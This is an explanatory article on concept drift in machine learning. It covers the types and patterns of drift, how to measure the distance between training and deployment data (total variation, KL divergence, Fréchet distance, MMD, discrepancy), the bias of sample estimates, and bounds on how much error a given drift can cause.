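# How test error grows as deployment data drifts away from training data

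## What concept drift is and why its size matters

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that people apply a machine-learning model to. The model learns from examples collected up to some date, and people then use it on later ones. If these differ from the training examples, the model usually makes more mistakes, even though it has not changed.

American high school yearbook portraits are a simple example of drift. *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly et al., 2015) collects 37,921 front-facing photographs of final-year pupils from yearbooks of 1905 to 2013. The format of the portraits stayed much the same throughout, but smiles widened from the 1900s to the 1950s, and the finger waves of the 1930s gave way to pin curls and later to the "winged" flip. The pupils also came from a changing part of the population, as fewer than one in ten American 18-year-olds finished high school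 in the early 1900s, compared with almost half by the end of the 1960s.

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell male from female pupils using only portraits from before 1970, then runs it on later ones. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes this split in its benchmark. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) reports a similar test with many cut-off years. The most accurate networks classified about 93% of unseen portraits from the training period correctly, but about 79% of later ones.

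### Errors on old data and on new data

A data distribution is the joint probability P(x, y) of an input x (such as a portrait) and its correct label y (such as male or female) at a given time. Concept drift has occurred between two dates if P(x, y) differs between them. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) and *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) both define the term this broadly. Others, including Holzinger and Colletti, use it only for a change in which label is correct for a given input. The broad sense is useful for estimating a model's decay, because other changes in the distribution can also reduce accuracy.

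Training error is the share of training examples the model gets wrong, and test error is the share of new examples it gets wrong. Theorists usually work with a loss, a penalty for each prediction. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error. The generalization gap is the model's expected loss on new data minus its loss on the training data.

Even without drift there is usually some gap, since a model fits the examples it learned from better than fresh ones of the same kind. With drift the gap splits into two parts:

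gap = (loss on later data − loss on fresh data from the training period) + (loss on fresh data from the training period − loss on the training data)

In an invented example, a classifier has an error of 2% on its training portraits, 7% on unseen portraits from the same years, and 21% on later portraits. Of the 19 percentage points between training error and error on later portraits, 5 come from ordinary overfitting and 14 from drift. More data from the old years can reduce the overfitting but will not, in general, remove the error caused by drift.

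A model can have a small gap between training and test error and still have a high test error. A crude model with 30% training error and 31% test error has a gap of one point, but it is a worse choice than a model with a larger gap and a lower test error. This difference matters when comparing a theorem about the gap with an experiment that measures test error.

### What can change

Gama and colleagues illustrate the kinds of change with the example of a classifier that sorts property news for a reader. The reader wants to buy a flat, so articles about dwellings are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not.

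If the news site appoints a new editor, the writing style changes, but articles about dwellings remain the relevant ones. This is input shift, which many papers call covariate shift or virtual drift. Different inputs occur, but the right label for each input stays the same. If a crisis brings more articles about dwellings and fewer about holiday homes, all in the old style, this is label shift, a change in how often each class occurs. If the reader buys a home and starts to plan a holiday, articles about dwellings become irrelevant and articles about holiday homes become relevant. The labelling rule has then changed, though the stream of articles may be the same as before.

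The boundaries are less clear than the example suggests. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that label shift can change the best answer for a given input wherever the classes overlap. Suppose the phrase "sea view" appears in 10% of articles about dwellings and 20% of articles about holiday homes. When the two kinds are equally common, an article with the phrase is about a holiday home with probability 2/3. If dwellings then rise to 80% of the articles, and the phrase stays as common as before within each kind, that probability drops to 1/3 and the best guess changes to a dwelling.

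An operator can detect input shift from the incoming data without labels, but has to check the model's answers against the truth to find a pure change in the labelling rule. The kinds of drift often occur together. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the yearbook decay to both input shift and a change in the labelling rule. Label shift can explain little of it, because the two sexes stay roughly balanced over the decades.

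### Why the size of the change matters

Data nearly always drifts, so reporting that it has drifted is not very useful without saying by how much. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) argued in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that the field needed numbers instead of labels such as "minor" or "severe", and they ran a small experiment to show why. They generated 100 artificial data streams in which each input had five attributes, each with three possible values. Each of the 243 possible combinations had one correct class out of three. After 100,000 examples, they abruptly changed the correct class for a chosen share of the combinations and observed how 13 standard learning algorithms responded.

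For every algorithm, a larger change produced a larger immediate jump in error. That is close to true by construction. A model that has learned the old rule perfectly will go wrong on exactly those inputs whose label has changed, so the size of the change simply is the new error. (An older measure, which Webb and colleagues trace to Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni, makes this explicit: it defines the rate of drift as the probability that the labelling rules at two successive moments disagree.)

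The second run is more informative. It kept the labelling rule fixed and changed only how often each combination occurred. In principle, this would not have increased a perfect model's error, but the actual error jumped, and it jumped further under larger shifts. The tree-based algorithms had not learned the right class for some rare combinations, and the shift made a number of those common.

Recovery was less closely tied to the size of the drift. After a change in the labelling rule, some algorithms took longer to recover from larger changes, while others took equally long whatever the size. One recovered faster when every label had changed than when half of them had. After a shift in the inputs, several tree-based algorithms ended with lower error when the shift was larger, because it supplied examples of cases that had been rare. These results cover one kind of artificial data, and Webb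 and colleagues call them preliminary. Still, they give a reason to treat the immediate damage and the later recovery separately, because the size of the drift predicted the damage fairly well but the recovery poorly.

### How the change unfolds

Two streams can move equally far and still cause different trouble, because they move in different ways. Four patterns recur in the literature.

- Abrupt drift is one sudden and lasting change from one distribution to another. Gama and colleagues give the case of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one of a different calibration.
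- Gradual drift is change in small steps, so that nearby times have similar data. A sensor that slowly wears out behaves like this.
- Periodic drift returns to earlier distributions in a regular order. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, mention the rise in spending each holiday season.
- Random drift consists of jumps between distributions in no predictable order, as when unforeseen shocks hit a stock market.

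Any of these patterns can occur with any kind of change in the data. For example, a labelling rule or the mix of inputs can shift overnight. Real streams also combine patterns. The weather follows a periodic cycle, returning to winter every year, but it changes in small steps.

The seasons also show why one distance is not always enough to describe a drift. Webb and colleagues separate the magnitude of a drift (the distance between its start and its end) from its path length (the sum of the small distances along the way). If the seasons repeat exactly, the magnitude over a full year is zero even though the path is long. A model trained on January data may do badly for months and then do well the next January.

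Authors use "gradual" drift to mean at least three things. For Webb and colleagues, it means that the distribution moves by no more than a set amount over any short interval during the drift. For Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, it means that an old and a new distribution coexist and a growing share of examples comes from the new one. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) writes this mixture as (1 − s) × old + s × new, where s climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The third meaning is that a rule or parameter slides continuously from one value to another. Many authors call this "incremental" drift, but *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) treats "incremental or gradual" as one name for slow change.

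Retraining can remove the error caused by one kind of gradual drift but not another, even when the two errors are the same size. Suppose readings from 0 to 100 are all equally likely, the correct label is "high" for any reading above 50, and this threshold moves to 60 over a year. If the threshold slides steadily, it is at 55 halfway through the year, and the old model is wrong on the 5% of readings between 50 and 55. A model retrained at that point could bring the error to zero. If instead half of the examples at that point follow the old threshold and half follow the new one, the old model is wrong on half of the readings between 50 and 60, which is also 5% of all readings. Retraining then can't reduce the error, because readings in that range carry both labels equally often and the model sees only the reading.

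Yao and colleagues use the word in yet another way. They included a data set in their benchmark only if performance on it dropped gradually from one period to the next. This rule is sensible for building a benchmark, but it defines drift by its effect on error, so these data sets cannot serve as neutral evidence on whether small changes in data cause small changes in error.

### A study that links distance, pattern and error

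Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025) examined the distance and pattern of drift together in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift*. They posted the study as a preprint in June 2025 and published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Network Science and Engineering* in 2026.

The setting is federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own examples, and a server averages the copies.

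Peng and colleagues report that average test error grows as the distance between data distributions increases, and that the difference in error between the drift patterns grows too. They take the first finding as support for their main theorem, which gives an upper bound on a form of the generalization gap. From the second, they conclude that knowing the pattern matters more when the data moves further. Both findings are short observations in an appendix, based on one figure with three panels that each measure distance in a different unit.

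The meaning of "average test error" here depends on their timetable, which divides time into slots of a day or more. The data distribution changes once in each slot. In a slot where it changes from B to C, the clients start with a model trained on data from B and the distribution before it, A. In the first stage, the model is in service while B still holds, so it handles a kind of data it was trained on. The second stage begins when C arrives. Accuracy falls, and the clients start to retrain on data from B and C. The stage ends when they deploy the new model, and the next slot starts with C as the familiar distribution.

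For each slot, Peng and colleagues take the model's error on the familiar distribution and its error on the next one, then average the two with equal weight over all slots. With errors of 10% and 30% (again invented), the average is 20%. An operator whose retraining takes up only a tenth of each slot would see an average closer to 12%, because the model would spend most of its time on familiar data. Their theory accounts for this by weighting each stage by its length, but their measured average does not.

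Peng and colleagues define three drift patterns as rules for choosing the next distribution from a fixed list arranged in a ring. Under periodic drift, the data either stays at its current distribution or moves to the next one in the ring. Under gradual drift, it moves to one of the two neighbours, forwards or backwards. Under random drift, it can jump to any distribution on the list. The three patterns don't include abrupt drift in the sense of a single lasting change, although every change in the model happens at one moment. "Gradual" here describes which distributions can follow each other, so the steps are small only if the neighbours are close. When Peng and colleagues increase the distance between distributions, the steps of gradual drift grow as well.

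### The order of the practical questions

Most models in service, federated or not, follow the same timetable, and their operators face a series of questions in order. The first is how far the data has moved since the model last learned from it. The answer depends on the measure of distance, since different measures can rank the same two changes differently. The second is how many errors that movement causes. In the property reader example, a change of interest can ruin the classifier while the articles stay the same, so the inputs alone can't answer this question. The third is the pattern in which the data moves. If last winter's distribution is about to return, last winter's examples are worth keeping, but after a lasting break they may do harm. Only then can the operator decide when to retrain and on which data, weighing the errors made during the timetable's second stage against what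 it would take to shorten that stage.

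## Measuring the distance between old and new data

Webb and colleagues write the magnitude of drift between times t and u as D(t, u), but leave the distance function D open because the most suitable one may vary by field. Calculating the magnitude therefore requires choosing which part of the distribution to compare, how to describe the inputs, which distance measure to use and how many examples to collect. These choices can change which of two drifts appears larger.

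### What to compare

Comparing the joint distribution of inputs and labels captures every kind of drift, but that distribution is hard to estimate, and a single distance doesn't show what changed. The alternatives are to compare the inputs P(x), the labels P(y), the labels given the inputs P(y | x), or the inputs given the label P(x | y). The last two each involve many distributions, such as one P(x | y) for every class. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee et al., 2017) averages the distances between them, weighting each by how common that input or class is over the two periods.

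One study measured the distance between satellite images of French farmland from 5 May and 29 November 2013. Each example was a small patch of land, described by seven bands of light and three indices (vegetation, water and brightness) and labelled with its land use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance was 0.68 for the inputs, 0.76 for the inputs within each land use, 0.48 for land use given the inputs, and 0.00 for land use alone. The labels came from a single map for the whole year, so their frequencies couldn't change, and monitoring them alone would have missed the drift.

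The 0.48 reflects the farming year. In May, winter wheat is still standing and a maize field is bare soil. By late November both fields are bare, so the same reading no longer indicates the same crop. When the inputs change but the class frequencies do not, P(y | x) can stay the same, because inputs can move within one class's region and leave every label correct. Webb and colleagues argue that P(y | x) must change in this case. It is safer to measure changes in the inputs and in P(y | x) separately than to infer one from the other.

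The measured distance also depends on the length of the periods compared. In the same paper's flight records, the inputs changed a lot from Friday to Saturday and again from Saturday to Sunday, yet the first two weeks were almost identical. Comparing single days mostly picks up the weekly timetable, while comparing whole weeks shows the slower changes.

### Pixels or features

Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing images because a slight camera movement changes nearly every pixel while the content stays the same. Researchers therefore usually pass images through a trained neural network and compare its internal activations, called features or embeddings.

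The distance then depends on what that network learned to distinguish. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports two tests of this with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Street images from Turkey were clearly further from a reference set of Indian streets than other Indian streets were, but sleeping cats did not differ clearly from standing cats. This is probably because ImageNet does not label cats by pose, so training did not require the networks to tell poses apart. If a model's job is to tell whether an animal is asleep, a distance measured with these networks would miss the most important drift.

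Simple summaries can also hide changes. *Gen-Fab*, a 2026 paper on predicting how tiny optical devices turn out when manufactured, compares sets of microscope images. One of its methods averages each set into a single image and takes a histogram of that image's brightness. The histogram would stay the same if every shape moved to another corner of the frame.

An operator can measure the distance using features from the deployed model or from a general-purpose network. The deployed model's features are closer to what drives its predictions, but retraining changes them, so distances measured before and after retraining are not comparable. A fixed general-purpose network avoids this problem but may pick up changes that do not affect the deployed model's predictions.

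### Total variation and KL divergence

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes z (for continuous data it becomes an integral). It equals the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. If dwellings rise from 60% to 80% of a stream of property articles and holiday homes fall from 40% to 20%, the distance is 0.2. It is symmetric, lies between 0 and 1, and obeys the triangle inequality: going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B.

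Total variation ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If a thermometer that always showed 20.0 degrees now always shows 20.1, the distance is 1, the same as if it now always showed 90. Webb and colleagues prove that adding an attribute never reduces the distance, and they warn that small differences across many attributes push it towards 1, where it can't be used to distinguish one drift from another.

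KL divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z) / Q(z)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution P from the old distribution Q is the average, over new data, of the logarithm of the ratio between each example's probability under P and its probability under Q. It has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is infinite if P gives positive probability to outcomes that have zero probability under Q. Suppose a sensor's readings were equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100, and a fault adds 1 to all of them. The total variation distance between the old and new readings is only 0.01. But readings between 100 and 101 had probability zero before, so dividing the new density by the old one means dividing by zero there, and KL(new‖old) is infinite. If the fault instead makes readings equally likely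 anywhere from 0 to 50, KL(new‖old) is log 2, about 0.69, while KL(old‖new) is infinite.

A change in the labelling rule also makes the KL divergence between the joint distributions infinite when each input has only one possible label. If the threshold for a "high" reading moves from 50 to 60, a reading of 55 with the label "low" goes from impossible to normal. The divergence is then infinite, even though the old model is wrong on only 10% of readings. This is a reason for caution with theorems stated in terms of KL divergence, including the one by Peng and colleagues.

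The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their input distributions plus the average divergence between their label distributions given the input. Yu, Shaker and colleagues (2020) use this rule in *Measuring the Discrepancy between Conditional Distributions* to isolate the change in P(y | x).

### Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy

The Fréchet distance avoids the problem of non-overlapping data by reducing each set of features to its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The usual formula is

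F = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature it reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The measure became standard for judging image generators, under the name Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), after the Inception network that supplies the features. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, explains it as a Wasserstein distance, which measures the least effort needed to move one heap of probability onto another, between two Gaussians. The formula gives the square of that distance.

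F is symmetric and always finite, but it does not measure differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. For example, if a feature used to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is now either −1 or +1 with equal probability, F is zero.

The scale of F is also arbitrary. Multiplying all features by 2 multiplies F by 4. In a simple mathematical model, *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) shows that the same loss of image quality produces a smaller F when the reference features spread over more dimensions. An F of 50 on one dataset may therefore reflect a milder change than an F of 20 on another. F alone also doesn't show which features moved, but *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) gives a way to split it exactly into contributions from separate directions in feature space.

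Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works with pairs of examples. It needs a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two examples are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2w²), which equals 1 for identical examples and fades towards 0 once they are several widths w apart. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if old and new examples are as similar to each other as examples within each period are. Its name comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest difference between a function's average values on the two distributions, across all functions in a certain smooth family.

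MMD is symmetric, and with the kernel above it is zero only if the distributions are equal. In practice, what it can detect depends on the width w. If w is very large, MMD detects little except a change in the mean, and if w is very small, every example looks unlike every other. Yu and colleagues list among MMD's drawbacks the need to tune w and the computation required to compare so many pairs.

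### Discrepancy

None of these measures depends on the kind of model in use. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, object to the L1 distance (twice the total variation) partly for this reason, and measure drift by its possible effect on a class H of models instead. Their labelled discrepancy is

disc_Y(P, Q) = max over h in H of |loss of h on Q − loss of h on P|.

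This is the largest change in loss that any model in the class can show. Computing it requires labels from both periods. A second version does without them by comparing two models with each other:

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |disagreement of h and h′ on Q − their disagreement on P|.

Suppose all the models in H identify birds by wing length alone, and the birds' colours change while their wing lengths don't. Total variation may be close to 1, but the unlabelled discrepancy is zero, which is sensible because none of the models uses colour.

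Both versions are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, but both can be zero for distributions that differ. The unlabelled version uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a change in the labelling rule alone. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that one can estimate it reliably from finite samples if the class of models is not too rich. This is a serious restriction for large neural networks, because if H contains models flexible enough to give any answers on the examples at hand, some pair of them will agree on every old example and disagree on every new one, and the estimate will be 1 even without drift.

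### The same shift in different measures

Suppose a single feature follows a Gaussian (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1, and its mean moves from 0 to δ while the spread stays the same. At a value x, the logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the old one is δx − δ²/2. The average of x over the new data is δ, so the average of the logarithm is δ² − δ²/2, and

KL(new‖old) = δ²/2.

The KL divergence is half the squared shift, in standard deviations, so doubling the shift quadruples it.

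The two distributions differ most on the event that x lies above the midpoint δ/2, because their density curves cross there. The new distribution gives this event probability Φ(δ/2), where Φ(a) is the share of a standard Gaussian below a. The old one gives it probability 1 − Φ(δ/2). The total variation distance is the difference, 2Φ(δ/2) − 1.

| Shift in standard deviations | Total variation | KL divergence | Fréchet distance (F) | MMD² with w = 1 |
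|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 2 | 4 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 8 | 16 | 1.074 |

If the models are all simple thresholds on this feature, including those that always give the same answer, the unlabelled discrepancy equals the total variation.

All the columns rise with the shift, but at very different rates. Between shifts of 2 and 4, KL quadruples, while total variation has little room left to grow. If a model's error rose in proportion to total variation, a plot of error against KL would flatten. Readers therefore need to know which measure is on the axis to interpret the shape of such a curve.

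The two measures can even rank different kinds of change in different orders. The faulty sensor that added 1 to every reading had an infinite KL divergence and a total variation of 0.01, so it ranks above every row of the table by KL and below every row by total variation.

By the same formulas, small shifts accumulate across features. If 100 independent features each shift by 0.2 standard deviations, the total variation is about 0.08 for any one feature. Together, the features shift by 2 standard deviations (0.2 × √100), and the total variation is 0.683. With 900 such features, it is 0.997.

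KL also breaks the triangle inequality. Two successive shifts of the mean by 1 have divergences of 0.5 each, which add up to 1, yet the direct divergence is 2. This makes KL unsuitable for measuring the path length of a drift. If the mean moves by 2 in n equal steps, the KL values add up to 2/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. F has the same defect, but its square root does not. Webb and colleagues prefer a true metric for reasons like these, and used the Hellinger distance, which is related to total variation but compares the square roots of probabilities.

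### How many examples

In practice, we have to estimate all of these distances from samples, and two samples from the same distribution differ by chance. The usual estimates of total variation, KL and the Fréchet distance therefore tend to be above zero even when the distribution has not changed.

The standard way to estimate total variation is to sort values into bins and compare the counts. Webb and colleagues divide each numeric attribute into five bins, which gives nearly 10 million (5¹⁰) possible combinations for the ten attributes of the satellite data. Most combinations will be empty in any sample of ordinary size, and if two samples share none, the estimated distance is 1 regardless of the true distance. Empty bins are a bigger problem for KL, because a single new example in a bin with no old ones makes the estimate infinite. Analysts often prevent this by adding a small amount to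 every bin, but the estimate then depends on the amount they choose.

Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins but also weaken as dimensions increase. Yu and colleagues tested one on pairs of artificial datasets, each with 500 examples, that differed in how the output depended on the inputs. It detected the difference every time with 3 input variables, but with 30 it detected a subtle change in the noise in 60% to 67% of runs for one type of data and 34% for another.

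In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that the error from estimating the Fréchet distance with sample means and covariances can grow as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of examples. The usual Inception features have d = 2,048, so d² is about 4 million, far more than the 50,000 images that researchers commonly use. In some of their tests on real images, the standard estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images. Their proof assumes that one distribution is known exactly, but drift is measured between two samples, and both add error.

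Using the same n for every comparison only partly corrects for the bias. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the size of the bias depends on the distribution as well as on n, so the estimates can rank two distances in the wrong order. But in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), cutting the sample from 50,000 to 25,000 images raised the distance by a nearly constant amount (0.66 on average, with standard deviation 0.16) and left the ranking unchanged. Those comparisons were all within one benchmark, and two periods of drifting data may differ more.

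Chong and Forsyth correct the bias by extrapolating to an infinite sample. Chen and colleagues describe a simple version, which computes F on one third of the N examples and again on the other two thirds, then subtracts the first value from twice the second. If the bias on n examples is a/n, it is 3a/N on the smaller part and 3a/(2N) on the larger. Doubling the second value doubles its bias to 3a/N, so the two biases cancel in the subtraction. A smaller bias of order 1/N² remains.

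MMD is easier to estimate from small samples than the Fréchet distance. Squared MMD has a simple unbiased estimator, which is right on average at any sample size and so sometimes gives a slightly negative number. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) applied it to Inception features and found that the estimates settled quickly as the sample grew, whereas the Fréchet estimate was still strongly biased at 10,000 images. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimator of the Fréchet distance exists.

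### Comparing with a baseline

A Fréchet distance is hard to interpret by itself because its scale is arbitrary and its estimate is biased. *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (Milbich, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) uses a random split of the same data as a reference point. For a set of bird photographs, the distance between the standard training and test sets, which contain different species, was 52.62, compared with 4.87 when the species were mixed and the photographs split at random. For a set of car photographs, the two values were 8.59 and 2.33. The standard car sets were not far from a random split, even though they had no car model in common.

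*Gen-Fab* (2026) reports a distance of 7,265.92 between its training and test images. For comparison, random halves of the training set were 1,912.6 apart, and random halves of the test set were 1,265.61 apart. The shift is real, but a sizeable part of the reported distance may come from having few images (the training set has 31 originals, plus rotated copies). The halves also contain fewer examples than the full sets, which inflates the baseline, so a fair comparison would use samples of equal size throughout.

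A bird-sound study shows what is lost without such a reference. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) measured how far recordings aimed at single birds differ from those made by fixed microphones in the field. The shift is between recording conditions rather than dates, but the calculation is the same. They cut the sound into five-second clips, extracted features with the Perch v2 network, computed F separately for each species, and averaged the results with equal weight. Working by species is a good way to keep a change in the species mix from counting as a change in the sounds.

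The results for their seven test sets ran from 7,621 to 10,925. They included species with as few as 20 clips in each set and used at most 500. A covariance matrix from 20 clips can show variation in at most 19 directions, and the tiny constant that they added to its diagonal keeps the arithmetic stable without supplying the missing information. Since they give no distance between two samples of the same kind, it is unclear how much of the 7,621 is drift. The ranking of the test sets is also uncertain if some have fewer clips per species than others. (Nor did the ranking match accuracy, as the models did best on the set with the third-largest distance.)

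### Angles, years and class imbalance

Many experiments report the setting that produced the change instead of an estimated distance. In the figure supporting their claim about distance and error, Peng and colleagues use three such substitutes: the distance between the centres of circles that define the classes, the angle by which they rotate images of handwritten digits, and the reciprocal of a parameter that controls class imbalance.

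Settings such as rotation angle are exact and take no effort to measure, but they have no common unit, and equal changes in a setting may not shift the data distribution by equal amounts. Rotating a digit by 360 degrees leaves it unchanged, while rotating it by 180 degrees makes a 6 look like a 9 but hardly changes a 0.

The imbalance parameter, 1/α, measures distance even less directly. Here α is the concentration parameter of the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random class mixes. When α is large, the classes are nearly balanced, and when it is small, a few classes dominate. So 1/α describes how lopsided the mixes tend to be, but two lopsided mixes can still resemble each other. With two classes, the average total variation between two random mixes is 1/3 at 1/α = 1 and never exceeds 1/2, so raising 1/α above 1 increases the average distance by at most 1/6.

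The number of years between old and new data is also an unreliable measure of how much they differ. In Australian electricity data that Webb and colleagues examined, three of the five inputs were constant until a market between the states opened on 2 May 1997, and varied substantially afterwards. The data drifted more in a month that included that date than in the many months before it.

A stand-in for distance can support a claim about order within one experiment, such as "error rose at each larger angle", but it can't be used to compare slopes between experiments. For example, "error rises by two points per unit of distance" would be meaningless across Peng and colleagues' three panels.

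### A procedure for measuring drift

1. Decide which change would matter. If only unlabelled data is available, compare the inputs, and label a small random sample of recent examples to check P(y | x) as well.
2. Fix the preprocessing and the feature network, and use the same ones for every date. Check that the features respond to a change known to matter for the task.
3. Choose the measure. Total variation suits a few categories, and MMD suits features when examples are scarce. Use the Fréchet distance only with large samples, and KL only where the old data covers everything that occurs in the new.
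4. Draw two separate samples from the old period and compute the distance between them. Repeat this with many random splits to get a range. Keep near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, on the same side of each split, or the baseline will be too low.
5. Compute the distance between old and new data with samples of the same size as in step 4. To test whether the difference could be chance, pool the two samples, reshuffle them many times and count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large. Lu and colleagues consider a test of this kind essential, because a distance alone can't separate drift from sampling noise.
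6. Repeat with half as many examples. If the distance changes much, the sample is too small for the number to stand by itself.
7. Report the distance together with the baseline, the measure, the features and the sample size. With enough data even a trivial drift will pass the test in step 5, so judge its size by how far it exceeds the baseline.

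## How much error a given distance can cause

The measured distance between training and deployment data limits how much a model's error can change from one to the other. The derivation of this limit is only a few lines long, and it also shows why the actual change is often much smaller.

### The limit from total variation

Let P be the old joint distribution of inputs and labels and Q the new one. A fixed model has loss ℓ(z), between 0 and 1, on an example z. Then

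new loss − old loss = Σ (Q(z) − P(z)) ℓ(z).

Examples that became rarer contribute negative terms, so leaving them out can only raise the sum. Examples that became more common contribute at most the probability they gained, since the loss is at most 1. All these gains together equal the total variation distance, so

new error ≤ old error + TV(P, Q).

Swapping P and Q shows that the error can't fall by more than TV either. If the loss can reach some larger value B, the error can change by at most B times TV. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural networks, has no upper limit, so no distance of this kind limits how much it can change.

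Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that TV ≤ √(KL/2), with the KL divergence taken in either direction. Therefore

new error ≤ old error + √(KL/2).

Once KL reaches 2, this allows the error to rise by 100 percentage points and so excludes nothing.

A model's error can rise by the full amount that the TV limit allows. In the earlier example, where the threshold for a "high" reading moves from 50 to 60, the joint distributions are 0.1 apart in total variation, and the old model's error rises by exactly 10 percentage points.

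### Separating the inputs from the labels

Estimating the TV between joint distributions requires labels from both periods. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, split the problem into a part that an operator can estimate from inputs alone and a part that depends on the labels. For any model h in a class H,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + disc(P, Q) + λ,

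where disc is the unlabelled discrepancy, the largest change in how often two models in H disagree. The third term is

λ = min over f in H of (old error of f + new error of f).

It is the lowest total error that any single model in the class can reach on the two distributions.

To derive the bound, let f be the model that attains this minimum. On new data, h can be wrong only where f is wrong or where h and f disagree. The rate at which h and f disagree on new data exceeds their rate on old data by at most disc. On old data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. The error of h on new data is therefore at most the sum of its error on old data, disc, and the errors of f on old and new data.

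Suppose the inputs stay the same and every label reverses. The discrepancy is zero, but a model that was wrong on a share e of the old data is wrong on 1 − e of the new data, so λ is 1. Nobody could tell this case from no drift by looking only at the inputs. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) explains that any useful guarantee therefore needs some assumption about how the old and new labels are related, and that estimating λ generally requires new labels.

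λ also depends on the class of models. If the labelling rule is a curve and H contains only straight lines, one line may fit the old inputs well and another the new ones, while no line fits both. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift*, prove a related result. Input shift alone can leave linear regression or a support vector machine without any single model that is close to the best in both periods. It can't do this to decision trees or nearest-neighbour methods, which are flexible enough to fit both regions at once. A particular tree can still fail on inputs that were rare in its training data, as in the experiment by Webb and colleagues.

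### Moving both classes towards the boundary

Suppose two equally common classes each follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, one with mean −1 and the other with mean +1. The best classifier answers "negative" below 0 and "positive" above it, and is wrong on 15.9% of examples. Both classes then shift upwards by δ, as if a sensor had lost its calibration, while the classifier keeps its threshold at 0. Its error becomes

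½ [Φ(δ − 1) + Φ(−δ − 1)],

where Φ(a) is again the share of a standard Gaussian below a. The first term covers negative examples that have moved above the threshold and the second covers positive examples still below it.

Each class moves by δ, so the joint distributions are as far apart as two Gaussians with that shift. Their TV is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1 and their KL divergence is δ²/2. The table compares the error with four upper bounds. Two of the bounds require a class of models, H, which here contains every threshold on the feature, including those so extreme that the model always gives the same answer. All values are percentages.

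| Shift δ | Actual error | Limit from labelled discrepancy | Limit from TV | Limit from √(KL/2) | Limit from disc + λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 47.6 |
| 0.5 | 18.8 | 24.6 | 35.6 | 40.9 | 61.2 |
| 1 | 26.1 | 32.6 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 77.6 |
| 2 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 84.1 | over 100 | over 100 |
| 3 | 48.9 | 49.0 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |

The error follows an S-shaped curve. It starts flat because 0 is the best threshold for the original data, so a small shift prevents nearly as many mistakes in one class as it causes in the other. For small δ, the error increases by about 0.12δ², so halving the shift cuts the increase to about a quarter. The curve is steepest near δ = 1.2, where the error rises by about 18 points per standard deviation. It then levels off towards 50%, because a classifier that labels everything positive is right on half the examples.

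If a model's threshold is poorly placed to begin with, drift can reduce its test error. With the threshold at 0.5, the same classifier would start at 18.8% error, and a shift of 0.5 would lower that to 15.9%.

The S shape also depends on the horizontal axis. Plotted against KL divergence instead of δ, the same errors rise fastest at the start and flatten from there on. For small drifts, error increases by roughly a quarter of the KL divergence, while the KL limit grows with the square root of the divergence. The limit is therefore loosest, relative to the actual increase in error, when the drift is small.

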